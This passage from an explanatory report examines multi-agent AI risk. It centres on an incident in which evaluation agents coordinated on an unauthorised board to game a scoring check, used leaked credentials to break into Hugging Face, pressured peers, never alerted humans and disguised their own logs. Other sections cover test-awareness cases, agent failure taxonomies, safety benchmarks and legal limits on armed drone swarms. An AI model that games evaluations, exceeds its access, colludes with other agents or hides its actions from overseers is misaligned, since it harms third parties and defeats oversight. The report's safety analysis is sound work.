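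At first the board worked by stigmergy, like the flood drones' shared map. When the listing grew too long to read easily, at least two agents separately thought of creating mailboxes. To start a new convention, one of them asked the other agents to leave replies in its mailbox, and the practice spread. By then agents were also addressing messages to one another and handing out work, so the group was no longer a swarm in the strict sense.

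OpenAI had already removed a similar board. In June agents had used the same service to communicate, and on 4 July they used it so heavily that it stopped working. OpenAI investigated, paused some of its tests and switched to a fresh copy of the service on 6 July, which erased the messages. It approved a restart the next day. The agents could still reach one another and still had reasons to do so, and by the following afternoon they were communicating there again, on a smaller board that came before the main one.

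### From a shared question to an attack

Within hours, agents on the board had worked out how to produce correct flags without solving their tasks. They did not rely on these flags because they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the scoring software would also check how they had obtained each one. OpenAI had not set up such a check, so the agents could have scored full marks by submitting the flags they had.

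More communication spread this mistaken belief along with everything else. The first agent included it in its notes to a newcomer, which then assigned other agents work based on it. Over the next day and a half, most of the activity on the board was an attempt to fool a check that did not exist.

The agents then looked for information about the scoring software elsewhere, including on Hugging Face. On 10 July one of them found and posted working login details for Hugging Face that someone had left exposed on the internet. Early the next morning the same agent got into files on the company's servers. Hundreds of agents switched to the attack, and by 12 July they had reached private databases and collections of code. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July.

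The agents carried out several steps of the intelligence cycle without a customer. They collected material to answer a question, shared it and acted on it, but no person had asked the question or approved the collection.

Wijk and colleagues report that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents on the board joined the attack. Participation was over 90 per cent among the 533 agents that were active on the board during the key period and had used it for at least four hours before the attack began. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most never used the board.

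An AI model also sorted the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons:

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scoring software, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Login details or computers that the group could use | 66 |
| Seeing what they could find | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
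| Resetting the program they were supposed to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The investigators did not have time to check these classifications closely. If they are roughly right, most agents joined because they thought the attack might help with their own problem, and relatively few because another agent told them to. In that case, an overseer could not have prevented the attack just by removing the agent that gave the orders.

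Some agents recognised that the attack was wrong. One refused to take part, and another avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's computers but kept using stolen login details. Such restraint was rare. One agent noted that the attack was outside its task, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A search of all the records found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a person, and none of those agents did.

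### A coordinator, holds and vetoes

About ten hours after the main board began, an agent arrived with the same task as the first agent and a much larger budget. The first agent sent it a file of notes. The new agent complained of duplicated work and began to divide the research among other agents, which often passed parts of it on to others.

While it was active, this coordinator sent about 10 per cent of the assignments on the board. Wijk and colleagues traced 30 randomly chosen agents and found that nine had received work from it, directly or through other agents. Nobody had given it authority over the other agents, but it had time and a useful collection of notes, and they had a reason to want someone to organise the work. Different agents later coordinated most of the attack on Hugging Face.

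The agents also developed rules for things they shared. An agent could be the "owner" of a file, which meant others should not change it. An agent could also use HOLD to tell others to wait, STOP to tell them to stop, and VETO to block a proposal.

In one case these rules worked well. A shared file disappeared while its owner was not responding. Another agent had a copy, but hesitated to break the rule that only the owner could write the file. It looked for an earlier case to follow, announced a countdown and restored the file when no one vetoed the plan. The owner later returned, thanked it and took over the file again.

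A veto also prevented one kind of harm. An agent that had gained access to someone else's email account considered writing to a researcher to ask for private data, and it asked the board for consent. Another agent vetoed the message because it would deceive a real person, and the first agent complied. The same group was breaking into a company's computers at about this time, so the rules restrained particular acts, chosen without human involvement, but did not make the whole operation acceptable.

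### Why agents risked their own tasks

Some of the group's experiments could end an agent's run or make its task impossible to complete. A lone agent would have had little reason to try them, because it could not have used the results afterwards, but in the group other agents could use the results posted on the board. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the group reached several goals that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone.

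The coordinator appointed recruiters to look for volunteers, mainly among agents that had little of their budget left. Many of these agents had already seen a flag obtained by cheating and wrongly believed that the scoring software would disqualify them. They therefore thought they would lose almost nothing by taking part in an experiment that might help hundreds of others, and they gave up more than they realized.

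Recruiters also pressured other agents. One agent agreed to an experiment and then tried to put it off for two hours. Another agent told the reluctant one that it had no score to lose and asked it to keep its promise. The reluctant agent weighed its remaining budget against fairness and the benefit to the group, and apparently decided to go ahead. A third agent agreed to end its run even though it had a very large budget left.

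The agents' willingness to help may have come from their training. One researcher told the investigators that the agents had learned to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, and they may have treated requests on the board as instructions. Testing this explanation was outside the investigation's scope.

Some agents held back. The agent that first proposed collecting information from the scoring process prepared its own experiment but removed it minutes before submitting, having estimated that the experiment was more likely to ruin its task than to help. Agents also stopped some experiments after other agents failed to return from them. In one case, seven agents stopped running within five minutes, and others were then warned not to repeat what the seven had apparently been doing.

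### Where coordination broke down

The rules worked only if agents read messages in time and chose to obey them. One agent announced a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for a veto, and went ahead when none came. Hardly any agent could have objected in that time, so the veto provided little supervision in practice. The duty officer's two-minute window for checking a boat could fail in the same way.

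Another agent found that something had changed the group's code despite its HOLD, and that the next job would run the wrong program as a result. It wrote that the agent responsible was either reckless or malicious. It could not have prevented the change because the shared board had no way to enforce a HOLD.

Another weakness was that any agent could post under any name. On 13 July one agent accidentally posted as another and set off an action it had not intended. The agents then began to sign messages with cryptographic keys, so that readers could confirm which messages came from the same sender. At least 19 agents posted keys, and they sent 429 signed messages. But at least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

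The group also drew firm conclusions from little evidence. Agents repeatedly predicted when their computers would next reset and urged others to prepare, but the predictions were wrong. False alarms from their own tests confused agents on the board, and some posted apologies.

Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment, including all eleven that the investigators' software had identified as the most important coordinators of the attack. Wijk and colleagues think something outside the agents' control ended the runs, but don't know what. Activity fell sharply afterwards. By the end of the study period, the agents had not found a general way to fool the scoring software, which was the goal of most of their work.

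### What the investigators could and could not establish

The agents had defeated the isolation between them, and some had also altered the records of what they did. At least 96 of about 1,300 records, or roughly 7 per cent, contained actions that the agent had disguised. The cases the investigators found were small tests and easy to recognise. The investigators found no sign that agents had succeeded in rewriting earlier parts of a record, but could not rule it out. Agents almost always wrote that they tampered to fool the scoring software, and only rarely mentioned hiding from people. Tampering makes the records less reliable whatever the motive, so an overseer needs at least one copy that the agents cannot reach.

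The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They could examine events from 26 June to 13 July, but almost all their material dated from 7 July or later. The agreement excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the security breach, earlier incidents during training and a later breach of OpenAI's own systems. It also excluded the question of whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

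After the second visit, the investigators had about 285 records, which turned out to contain only about 30 per cent of the relevant activity. They learned from the larger set collected on the third visit that some agents had disguised their actions. To check how complete this set was, they tried to trace 100 randomly chosen messages to their senders. They found the exact action behind 93 and a likely source for six more. They estimate that the set contained a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board.

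The investigators could not read all of this, so they relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that had run about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. The analysis agents made mistakes and tended to accept the viewpoint of the agents whose records they were reading. One summary did not make clear that an agent had submitted a harmful change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent description. The investigators did not catch the analysis agents lying, but were not confident that they would have noticed a lie. The broad account is much more reliable than any single account of an agent's motives, because it rests on many messages and records.

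OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published account and limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty. It also commented on structure, emphasis and tone. Wijk and colleagues state that, except where noted, the company removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis.

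### Competing readings

Coordination can explain each step of the incident, from the request for ideas to the attack, without supposing that the agents became conscious or formed a group mind. Their talk of a "collective" is not evidence that they did. Many agents faced the same obstacle, ran on similar models and found a place to leave messages. Their training may also have encouraged them to help one another.

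The incident is just as serious on this reading. Hammond and colleagues think it reasonable to say a group has a goal if that helps predict what the group does. By that standard, the agents on the board had, as a group, the goal of fooling the scoring software. Many of them had started looking for ways to cheat before they found the board, so the goal did not emerge from the group, but the group's abilities and scale did. The incident is therefore a strong candidate for an example of emergent agency, which Hammond and colleagues could not illustrate in 2025.

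The incident looks more alarming if we give more weight to what the agents knew. They recognised that the attack was outside their task, continued because others were taking part, and did not tell anyone. A safeguard that relies on at least one agent refusing or raising the alarm would have failed, despite about 700 chances to work. This is good evidence against relying on agents to police one another, but weaker evidence about what they would do with more power or in a more harmful operation, which the investigators did not study.

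The terms of access are open to criticism. OpenAI defined the period, decided which data to provide and could redact the account, and the investigators depended on its cooperation. They acknowledge that their wish not to discourage other companies from admitting outsiders affected some of their judgements during drafting and redaction. But OpenAI provided more than a thousand unredacted records and twice invited the investigators back when they pointed out gaps, and the account is unflattering to the company. The terms give more reason to suspect that the account omits something important than that what it describes is wrong. The arrangement was also voluntary, and is no substitute for a legal duty to report and investigate incidents.

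Finally, the conditions were unusual. Many tasks were impossible, some agents had enough budget to run for days, and the tests rewarded skill at breaking into computers. OpenAI had deliberately switched off the software that normally blocks dangerous cyber activity by GPT-5.6 Sol. Wijk and colleagues think this software would probably have stopped many of the actions in the attack, but they did not test this. About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not plan to release.

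These conditions probably explain much of the scale, but agents have also built unauthorised message boards elsewhere. OpenAI's agents had been using them in training since May, and there are reports of similar boards in incidents with other companies' agents. Agents can also face impossible tasks outside tests. If the duty officer asks the reading agents to confirm that a building is empty and no source shows whether it is, they need a way to report that they cannot answer, and a reward for doing so.

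## Testing a group of agents before and during use

The service can give one reading agent a few posts that leave it unclear whether a building is empty, and check whether the agent reports that it cannot tell. Passing this test does not guarantee that thirty agents will work well together, because some failures appear only when agents act on one another's output.

### Two safe rules that fail together

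Suppose every place on the flood map has a priority from 0 to 10. The reading agents lower a place's priority by 5 once a drone is on its way, so that a second drone doesn't go there. The drones drop any task with a priority below 5 to avoid wasting time on minor calls. Each rule is sensible and would pass a test on its own.

A block of flats that needs photographing has a priority of 8. A drone sets off, which lowers the priority to 3, so the drone turns back. With no drone on its way, the priority returns to 8 and the drone sets off again. It repeats this until its battery runs low, without ever photographing the flats. A test with one drone and one reading agent would reveal the fault within minutes. Lowering the priority only for the other drones would fix it.

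*The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) concludes from accidents of this kind that checking each component cannot replace checking the whole system.

### The order of tests

Reid and colleagues recommend four stages, each exposing people to slightly more risk than the last: simplified simulations, realistic tests in isolation, a limited pilot and monitored use. The flood service could divide the work into six:

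1. Single agent. One reading agent sorts a few hundred posts that a person has already sorted, and one drone searches a field where the testers have placed dummies. The results are a baseline for judging the group.
2. Small group. Two or three agents hand work to one another. The testers put in the post about the school and check that the insulin is still mentioned at the end.
3. Full group in simulation. All thirty agents work through a recorded or invented flood, with the same models, instructions and tools as in real use. The testers run each flood many times, because the agents may act differently each time.
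4. Full group with lost members and false inputs. The testers remove three drones, cut the link between two halves of the group, make one agent malfunction and post from twenty fake accounts.
5. Field trial. The group works in a small real area, with extra supervisors and strict limits on what it may do.
6. Monitoring in use. The service keeps measuring the group during real floods.

The fourth stage is necessary because an ordinary simulation may never produce the rare combination of faults that causes a disaster. Reid and colleagues warn against treating the absence of failures as evidence of safety, and suggest deliberately causing faults. They also advise keeping the people who do this independent of the team that has to deliver the system on time.

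Extra supervisors in a field trial may correct coordination failures that would go unnoticed with normal staffing, so the last part of the trial should use only the duty officer. The trial should also include objects that are hard to recognise, unlike the printed tags in the OFFSET exercises.

If a stage gives results that earlier stages did not predict, the testers should find out why before continuing. They should also repeat the tests after any change to the agents. Reid and colleagues note that even rewording an agent's instructions can change how the group behaves, and suggest trying several wordings with the same meaning.

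### What to measure

| Measure | Definition | Bad value in the flood |
|---|---|---|
| Time to detection | Time from the start of the search, or from the first post, until the officer hears of an emergency | Drones take more than 56 minutes on average, the time for a plain sweep in fixed strips |
| False alarms | Share of requests that turn out to be unjustified | More than nine in ten boat requests, given the 10 per cent threshold |
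| Calibration | Match between stated probabilities and how often the claims are true | Only 60 of 100 claims rated at 90 per cent are true |
| Duplicated work | Share of the area flown that repeats earlier photographs | 22 per cent in the first hour, no better than random search |
| Message load | Messages or tokens per agent, and how fast the total grows with the group | Twice as many agents send four times as many messages |
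| Decline as agents are lost | Share of normal performance that remains | Losing three of ten drones costs much more than 30 per cent of the coverage |
| Time to stop | Time from a person's order until the last agent stops acting | Longer than the two minutes allowed for vetoing a boat |

A group of agents that never finds the hardest cases can still have a short average detection time, because the average leaves out the cases it misses. The testers should therefore count missed emergencies separately and also report the slowest detections.

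A calibration test needs enough claims to rule out bad luck. If each of 100 independent claims really has a 90 per cent chance of being true, between 84 and 96 of them will usually be true. A result of 60 means the agents are overconfident, and every threshold the service has set will be wrong.

The slowest agent determines how long the group takes to stop. If nine drones land within ten seconds but the tenth is out of radio contact and flies on for twenty minutes, the group takes twenty minutes to stop. Testers should also measure how long a person takes to notice that something is wrong, since nobody gives the order to stop before then.

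*MAESTRO* (2026), a set of tests for groups of language-model agents, found that groups often finish with a wrong result and no error message. Language models asked to judge why the groups had failed disagreed with one another, even when given the correct answer. Testers therefore need cases with known answers, and people should check a sample of any model's judgements. Reid and colleagues advise repeating that check whenever the task, the group or the judging model changes.

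### How much a clean record proves

Suppose the group completes n simulated floods without a failure. If each flood has a probability p of causing one, and the floods are independent, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the record, set this chance to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 ÷ n

If a group handles n floods without a failure, its failure rate is at most about 3 divided by n, with 95 per cent confidence. The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded from 2.996. After 300 floods without a failure, the rate could still be as high as 1 per cent. A group with that rate would get through 300 floods without a failure about one time in twenty.

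Lowering the bound on the failure rate to 0.1 per cent takes 3,000 test floods without a failure. Whether a 1 per cent bound is good enough depends on how often the service uses the group and how much harm a failure would do. Over twenty real floods, a 1 per cent failure rate gives an 18 per cent chance of at least one failure.

If the group fails once in 300 floods, the bound rises to about 1.6 per cent. If the developers then fix the fault, they have to start the count again and can't include the other 299 floods as successes, because the repaired group is a different group.

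The floods must also be independent. If the testers run ten recorded floods thirty times each, they have 300 runs but only ten floods. If the features of a flood determine whether the group fails, the bound is about 26 per cent, not 1 per cent.

### Larger groups, new terrain and adversaries

The bound applies only to the group and conditions that produced the record.

A larger group has more ways to fail. Ten drones form 45 pairs that could get in each other's way, and twenty form 190. Errors can also spread more easily. If each agent sends its findings to eight others instead of four, each misled agent misleads twice as many others on average. If that average rises from 0.8 to 1.6, an error that would have died out keeps spreading. Tests in which the smaller group handles only correct information would not reveal this risk.

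New terrain brings conditions that the tests did not cover. If all 300 simulated floods were on open farmland, the service has not tested the group in a steep valley that blocks radio signals. The failure rate there could be 20 per cent even though the group did not fail in any of the simulations.

An adversary looks for the inputs that make the group fail. Suppose one post in 10,000 would send every boat to the wrong place. A test with 300 random posts has a 3 per cent chance of including one. An attacker who finds one can use it every time, so the average failure rate no longer shows how often the group will fail.

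Reid and colleagues suggest estimating the failure rate in real use by multiplying the simulated rate by a safety factor, which should be larger for a less realistic simulation. With a factor of 3, a simulated rate of 2 per cent becomes 6 per cent. If testing produces no failures, the observed rate is zero and multiplying it has no effect, so the service should apply the factor to the upper bound instead. This would raise the 1 per cent bound to 3 per cent. No factor can account for a kind of attack that nobody tested. The choice of factor is a judgement, which the service can revise after the field trial.

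### A test that became an incident

A clean record can mislead, as a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) shows. On 28 July 2026, AISI's security team detected unusual data leaving its research systems during a routine cyber evaluation. AISI had run one challenge 122 times across several models. In 10 of these runs, an agent had acted without permission against real people or organisations on the internet, and AISI counted 19 such actions. According to Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026), agents tried to persuade a volunteer who maintained public software to accept malicious code, but the volunteer refused.

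CPO Magazine reports that AISI had given earlier models the same access to the internet. Those models had never used it to attempt real attacks, so AISI judged the risk acceptable and did not watch the runs live. But the earlier runs were evidence only about the earlier models, no matter how many of them were clean.

The 122 runs were not independent either. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes how agents coordinated across runs through public code repositories and used accounts that other agents had created. The rate of bad runs (10 in 122, or 8 per cent) is therefore not an estimate of how often an isolated agent would misbehave, because some agents could build on what others had left behind. Testers should erase everything between runs, including anything the agents have left on outside services.

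AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (1 October 2026) describes live monitoring, redesigned evaluations and tighter controls on internet access. AISI has now resumed most of its testing.

### Agents that suspect they are in a test

A test is less informative if the agents behave differently when they think the environment is simulated. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 cybersecurity test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access.

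The three models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached real systems but continued. Mythos 5 noted that it was on the live internet and that its actions would be a real attack, but then reasoned that it was in a simulation after all. An unreleased research model concluded that its target was real and stopped, though later than Anthropic would have wanted.

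Three incidents are too few to establish a pattern, and the models' written reasoning may not show what determined their actions. AISI is also unsure when its agent recognised that its actions were real. But these cases show that a test can make agents look more dangerous than they would be in use, if they attack because they think the target is simulated. A test can also make them look safer, if they are more careful when they expect someone to check.

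The flood service can check for this by running the same posts twice, once labelled as an exercise and once unlabelled. It should replay them at their original pace and keep the spelling mistakes and irrelevant chatter. If the agents do worse in one version, the service should plan for the worse result. If they do equally well in both, they may still have recognised the unlabelled version as a test.

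### Formal specifications for drone missions

For drones, testers can replace a vague goal such as "keep watching the area" with a statement that a computer can check. Linear temporal logic adds terms such as "always", "next" and "eventually within a time limit" to ordinary logic. A requirement for the flood might be:

always, for every square: eventually within 2 hours, a drone photographs it

Ten drones can meet this requirement, because they complete a full sweep in 1 hour 51 minutes. Nine would need about 2 hours 3 minutes. A program that checks the plan would therefore show that losing one drone breaks the requirement, and the service would know it needs a spare.

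In July 2026, Rastgoftar (2026), in *Distributed Continuous Aerial Surveillance by UAS Swarms Under Formal Mission Specifications*, wrote seven such requirements for a group of surveillance drones. Some drones, called anchors, stay still and broadcast their positions, while workers move around and take turns being replaced. The requirements are:

1. The anchors never move.
2. The positions at the end of one phase become the starting positions for the next.
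3. The teams of workers rotate in a fixed order.
4. Each worker gets inside the triangle formed by its three assigned neighbours before the phase ends.
5. Each worker comes within a set distance of its target position before the phase ends.
6. Each worker receives information from exactly three neighbours.
7. By the end of the last phase, the group has observed the required share of the area.

Rastgoftar proves that the workers will settle into their intended positions under conditions such as stationary anchors and suitable control settings. The simulation used five anchors and 12 workers, and replaced three workers at a time over eight phases. It required full coverage of a 52-by-52-metre area, which one flood drone would photograph in under two seconds.

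The simulation did not include crashed drones, broken links or false inputs, so it corresponds to the third stage of testing, not the fourth. A proof holds only while its assumptions are true. If an anchor drifts in the wind, the guarantee no longer applies, although monitoring software could raise an alarm when the requirement is broken. The seven requirements cover only where the drones go, so a group could meet all of them while its image software missed every person on a roof.

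### Fourteen ways for language-model groups to fail

Nobody can write such exact requirements for a group of agents that reads and summarises posts. Testers can instead look for known kinds of failure. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) identified 14 kinds from records of seven multi-agent systems, which failed on 41 to 86.7 per cent of their tasks.

| Where the failure arises | Failure | Share of failures |
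|---|---|---|
| Design of the system | Repeating finished steps | 15.7% |
| | Not knowing when to stop | 12.4% |
| | Disobeying the task instructions | 11.8% |
| | Losing earlier parts of the conversation | 2.8% |
| | Disobeying the assigned role | 1.5% |
| Between agents | Acting against its own stated reasoning | 13.2% |
| | Drifting away from the task | 7.4% |
| | Not asking when something is unclear | 6.8% |
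| | Restarting the conversation | 2.2% |
| | Ignoring another agent's input | 1.9% |
| | Withholding information | 0.9% |
| Checking the result | Checking wrongly | 9.1% |
| | Checking partly or not at all | 8.2% |
| | Stopping too early | 6.2% |

Human experts first agreed on the definitions. Their labels agreed at 0.88 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Cemri and colleagues used a language model to label 1,642 records, and its labels agreed with the experts' at 0.77. This is good agreement for such a task, but small differences between the shares in the table may not be meaningful.

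The flood service can add checks in three places, one for each group of failures: the instructions given to each agent, the handovers between agents and the test for whether the work is finished. Cemri and colleagues raised the success rate by 9.4 percentage points with one redesign and 15.6 with another, without changing the underlying model. A buyer whose group of agents fails should therefore look at the group's design before paying for a better model.

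The study used models from the time of GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, so the shares have probably changed. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the taxonomy to newer models that carried out investigations. Wrong checking was the failure that best distinguished failed runs from successful ones. With Gemini 3 Flash, it appeared in 66 per cent of failed runs and 14 per cent of successful ones. Part of this gap follows almost by definition, since a group that approves a wrong answer has checked it wrongly. Wrong checking also appeared in half of GPT-OSS-120B's successful runs, so a correct final answer does not show that the verifier works.

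The taxonomy also assumes that the agents share an orchestrator and a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studies agents that have different owners and keep some information private. Some of the 14 failures, such as losing a shared conversation, do not arise there, while other failures arise only because the agents answer to different people. Organisations increasingly face this situation. Solomon's *When AI agents interact* (2026) describes new research from the Australian AI Safety Institute on agents that deal with the agents of partners, suppliers and customers. If a neighbouring county lends the service its drones, the two groups need to be tested together, even if each has passed its own test.

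### What safety benchmarks leave out

A supplier may offer benchmark scores as evidence that a group is safe. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) reviews 40 safety benchmarks for language-model agents published between April 2023 and March 2026. Nine of them mainly cover risks in groups of agents, the largest number for any type of risk.

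All nine benchmarks run in isolated environments with a limited set of tools. Six measure only safety, so a group that refused to do anything could get a perfect score. None tests whether one agent's failure cascades through the others, or what happens when a group works together for a long time. These are the conditions under which agents attacked Hugging Face. No benchmark of any kind was designed mainly to test robustness, such as whether agents act the same way when someone rewords a request.

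AgentLeak, one of the nine, tests whether groups of agents expose private information in 1,000 scenarios from fields such as healthcare and finance. Auditors who looked only at the final output would have missed 41.7 per cent of the violations, because the information leaked through messages between agents or other internal channels. A flood service should therefore inspect those messages as well as the reports that reach the officer.

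SafeAgents compares different arrangements of agents under attack. On one set of dangerous programming tasks, attacks succeeded 62.5 per cent of the time against a single agent and 83.7 per cent against a centralised group. An orchestrator that catches accidental errors may therefore not protect against deliberate manipulation.

Li and colleagues also ran twelve models on four of the benchmarks and found almost no agreement between the benchmarks' safety rankings. Agreement was 0.10 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (identical rankings). GPT-5.4 was among the safest models at refusing harmful requests, with an unsafe score of 0.04. But it scored 1.00, the worst possible result, on a test of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent reads. Grok 4.20 was the least safe model on the first test and the safest on the second.

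This disagreement is weaker evidence against benchmarks than it may seem. The four benchmarks measure different dangers, so they need not rank models the same way. On one benchmark, ten of the twelve models tied with no successful attacks, so it could hardly rank them. Each of those ten had only 50 test cases, and Li and colleagues calculate that the true rate of successful attacks could still be as high as 7 per cent. The 3 ÷ n rule gives 6 per cent because it puts the whole 5 per cent allowance for error on one side.

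None of the four benchmarks tests a group of agents. A buyer should ask for results on the danger that matters to them, such as hidden instructions in public posts, and then test the whole group for it.

### Monitoring during a flood

The service should record the group's normal values during the field trial and set limits before the first real flood. Suppose 4 per cent of claims normally lack support in their sources, and a person checks 50 claims an hour. About two will usually fail. Six or more would fail by chance less than 2 per cent of the time, so a sixth failure in an hour is a good reason to investigate. But the officer would probably get two or three false alarms by applying this limit every hour for a week.

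The service can also mix in old posts with known answers to check whether the agents still read them correctly. Software must remove any claims based on these posts before they reach the officer, who may otherwise send a boat to a flood that ended years ago.

New models, tools and instructions should go through the earlier stages again before they join a live search. If a supplier replaces the model without telling the service, all the test results could be out of date. The contract should therefore fix the model version for the flood season or require notice of any change.

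The officer should practise stopping the group, including drones that are out of radio contact, and know what will replace it. The drones could return to fixed strips, which they can cover without communicating with each other, while a single reading agent sorts the posts for a person to check. This would be slower, so the service should test it too, in advance, so that an officer can stop a faulty group and still have some help.

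## Rules for groups of machines that can use force

If the flood service is slow to stop a faulty group of agents, boats go to the wrong places and people wait longer for help. The same delay in an armed force may let its machines kill people the force had no right to attack.

The law of armed conflict, also known as international humanitarian law, limits what a force may attack and how. Governments wrote its main treaties before armed swarms existed, so commanders and lawyers have to apply general rules to groups of machines.

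### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

People who plan or order an attack must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions to protect them, as A News explains in *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, sets out these three basic duties in detail. The United States and Türkiye have not joined it, although the United States accepts the basic duties.

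The rule of distinction requires attackers to aim only at combatants and military objects. Suppose twelve armed drones search a town that contains five military lorries and 300 civilian ones. Their software recognises all five military lorries but also identifies 1 per cent of the civilian ones as military. The supplier can truthfully call the software 99 per cent accurate, yet three of the eight lorries on the target list are civilian. A second drone that checks the list with the same software will probably confirm the mistakes.

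Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The law gives no formula for this, so a commander has to judge it. A group of drones can cause excessive harm even if each drone stays within its own limit. Suppose six drones attack a command post, and the software in each allows a strike that is expected to harm at most one civilian. The whole attack could then harm six. The limit therefore has to apply to the group. If the drones may lose contact with one another, the commander has to divide the limit among them before they leave.

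Precautions include checking the target, choosing a weapon that reduces harm to civilians, and cancelling the attack if it becomes clear that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. A drone out of radio contact may strike after the commander has cancelled the attack. A commander who expects this should restrict the drone beforehand to a place and time where it is very unlikely to encounter civilians.

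### Reviewing a drone, its software or the group

Article 36 of the Protocol requires a state to review any new "weapon, means or method of warfare" and determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. For an armed swarm, lawyers first have to decide what the review covers.

Reviewers who examine only one drone can assess its explosive, camera and accuracy, but they will not find out that six individually permitted strikes can add up to an excessive attack. If they review only the software, they can examine how it recognises and assigns targets, but the same software could control drones with very different explosives.

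It is best to review the group as a whole, including its drones, software, radio links and intended use, because its effects depend on all of them. The phrase "means or method" is broad enough to allow this. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by a UN group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems, also fits this view. It described such a system as an integrated combination of "one or more weapons" and technological components, which could include twelve drones under shared software. However, the experts wrote that description to define which systems they were discussing, not what a legal review must cover.

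A practical objection is that a group changes constantly. With two models of drone and up to twelve machines, there are 90 possible mixes, or 270 if the group can run any of three software versions. Nobody can test them all. Reviewers can instead approve a range, such as no more than twelve drones of named models, with named software and explosives, in open country. Anything outside the range needs another review. Reviewers should still examine each part, since an illegal explosive remains illegal when a group carries it.

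Governments have not agreed on when a change to a weapon requires a new review. In September 2026, delegates met to prepare a conference on the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty under which governments discuss autonomous weapons. The American and French delegates both listed the review of modified systems as unfinished work, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an unofficial automatic transcript. The question is urgent for swarms because a software update could change how all the drones divide targets among themselves without altering the hardware.

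### An approved target and a different drone

At 14:00 an officer approves an attack on a military fuel lorry, and the group assigns drone 3. At 14:02 drone 3 develops a fault, and the software passes the task to drone 7 without human approval. At 14:04 a bus breaks down near the lorry. Drone 7 arrives at 14:06 with the lorry's position and a record of the officer's approval.

| | When the officer approved | When drone 7 arrives |
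|---|---|---|
| Target | Fuel lorry | The same lorry |
| People nearby | None | Thirty on a bus 20 metres away |
| Danger from the explosive | Within 10 metres | Within 25 metres |
| Age of the officer's picture | Less than a minute | Six minutes |

The officer's approval should no longer count, because only the target is still the same. The officer approved a smaller explosive when the scene was empty. The change of drone matters apart from the delay, because the bus would have been outside the danger area of drone 3's explosive.

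The law requires someone to cancel the attack if it becomes apparent that the harm would be excessive, but no person may be aware of the evidence. Suppose drone 5 photographed the bus and marked it on the group's shared map, but nobody saw the picture and drone 7's software did not check the map. The Protocol does not state whether the harm is "apparent" when only machines hold the information. The duty to check the target is clearer. If drone 7 could easily have compared the map with the original picture, or sent a new picture to the officer, the force would find it hard to argue that it had taken every feasible precaution.

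If the lorry drives away and drone 7 attacks another of the same type instead, the group has chosen a target that no person approved. The chair of the UN experts made a similar distinction on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript. He explained that a "specific group of targets" meant one that the people planning or carrying out the attack had determined themselves, such as a particular formation. If people name only a category and the system picks targets within it, the system counts as a lethal autonomous weapon.

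By that reasoning, an officer could approve an attack on a column of six vehicles and let the drones divide the six among themselves. But if a seventh vehicle, possibly an ambulance, joined the column, the software would have to determine whether the approval covered it. The approval should therefore cover only the six vehicles the officer saw, rather than the column as a whole.

The same weapon can be semi-autonomous or autonomous, depending on how it is used. The United States, in *Agenda item 5(b)* (2020), gave the example of a missile that can recognise tanks. American policy treats the missile as semi-autonomous if an operator fires it at a particular tank they have identified, but as autonomous if the operator fires it to circle over an area and find a tank by itself. Another statement, *Agenda item 5(a)* (2020), also distinguished weapons that carry out a person's intention to strike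 a specific target from weapons activated without such an intention.

An approval also becomes less reliable with time. Suppose civilians come near the lorry at random, on average once every 30 minutes. The chance that someone has arrived within t minutes is:

1 − e^(−t/30)

In a town where someone passes every half hour on average, the chance that someone has passed since the use of force was approved is 6 per cent after two minutes, 18 per cent after six and 39 per cent after fifteen. In a desert where someone passes once a day on average, it is 0.4 per cent after six minutes. An approval should therefore expire much sooner in a town.

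The officer's approval could specify the lorry, the largest permitted explosive, the most civilian harm the officer would accept and an expiry time. Software could then pass the task to another drone only within those limits, and only if a new picture matched the old one. Otherwise drone 7 would have to refer the decision to the officer, or break off the attack if it had no radio link. The force would miss some genuine targets as a result, and more when an enemy jams its radios.

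### What the experts agreed in September 2026

The 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states, restricts weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its experts on autonomous weapons met for 30 days between 2024 and 2026 and adopted a final report by consensus at the end of their September session. The report lists elements that are not binding but could form part of an "instrument", a word that can mean anything from a treaty to a political declaration.

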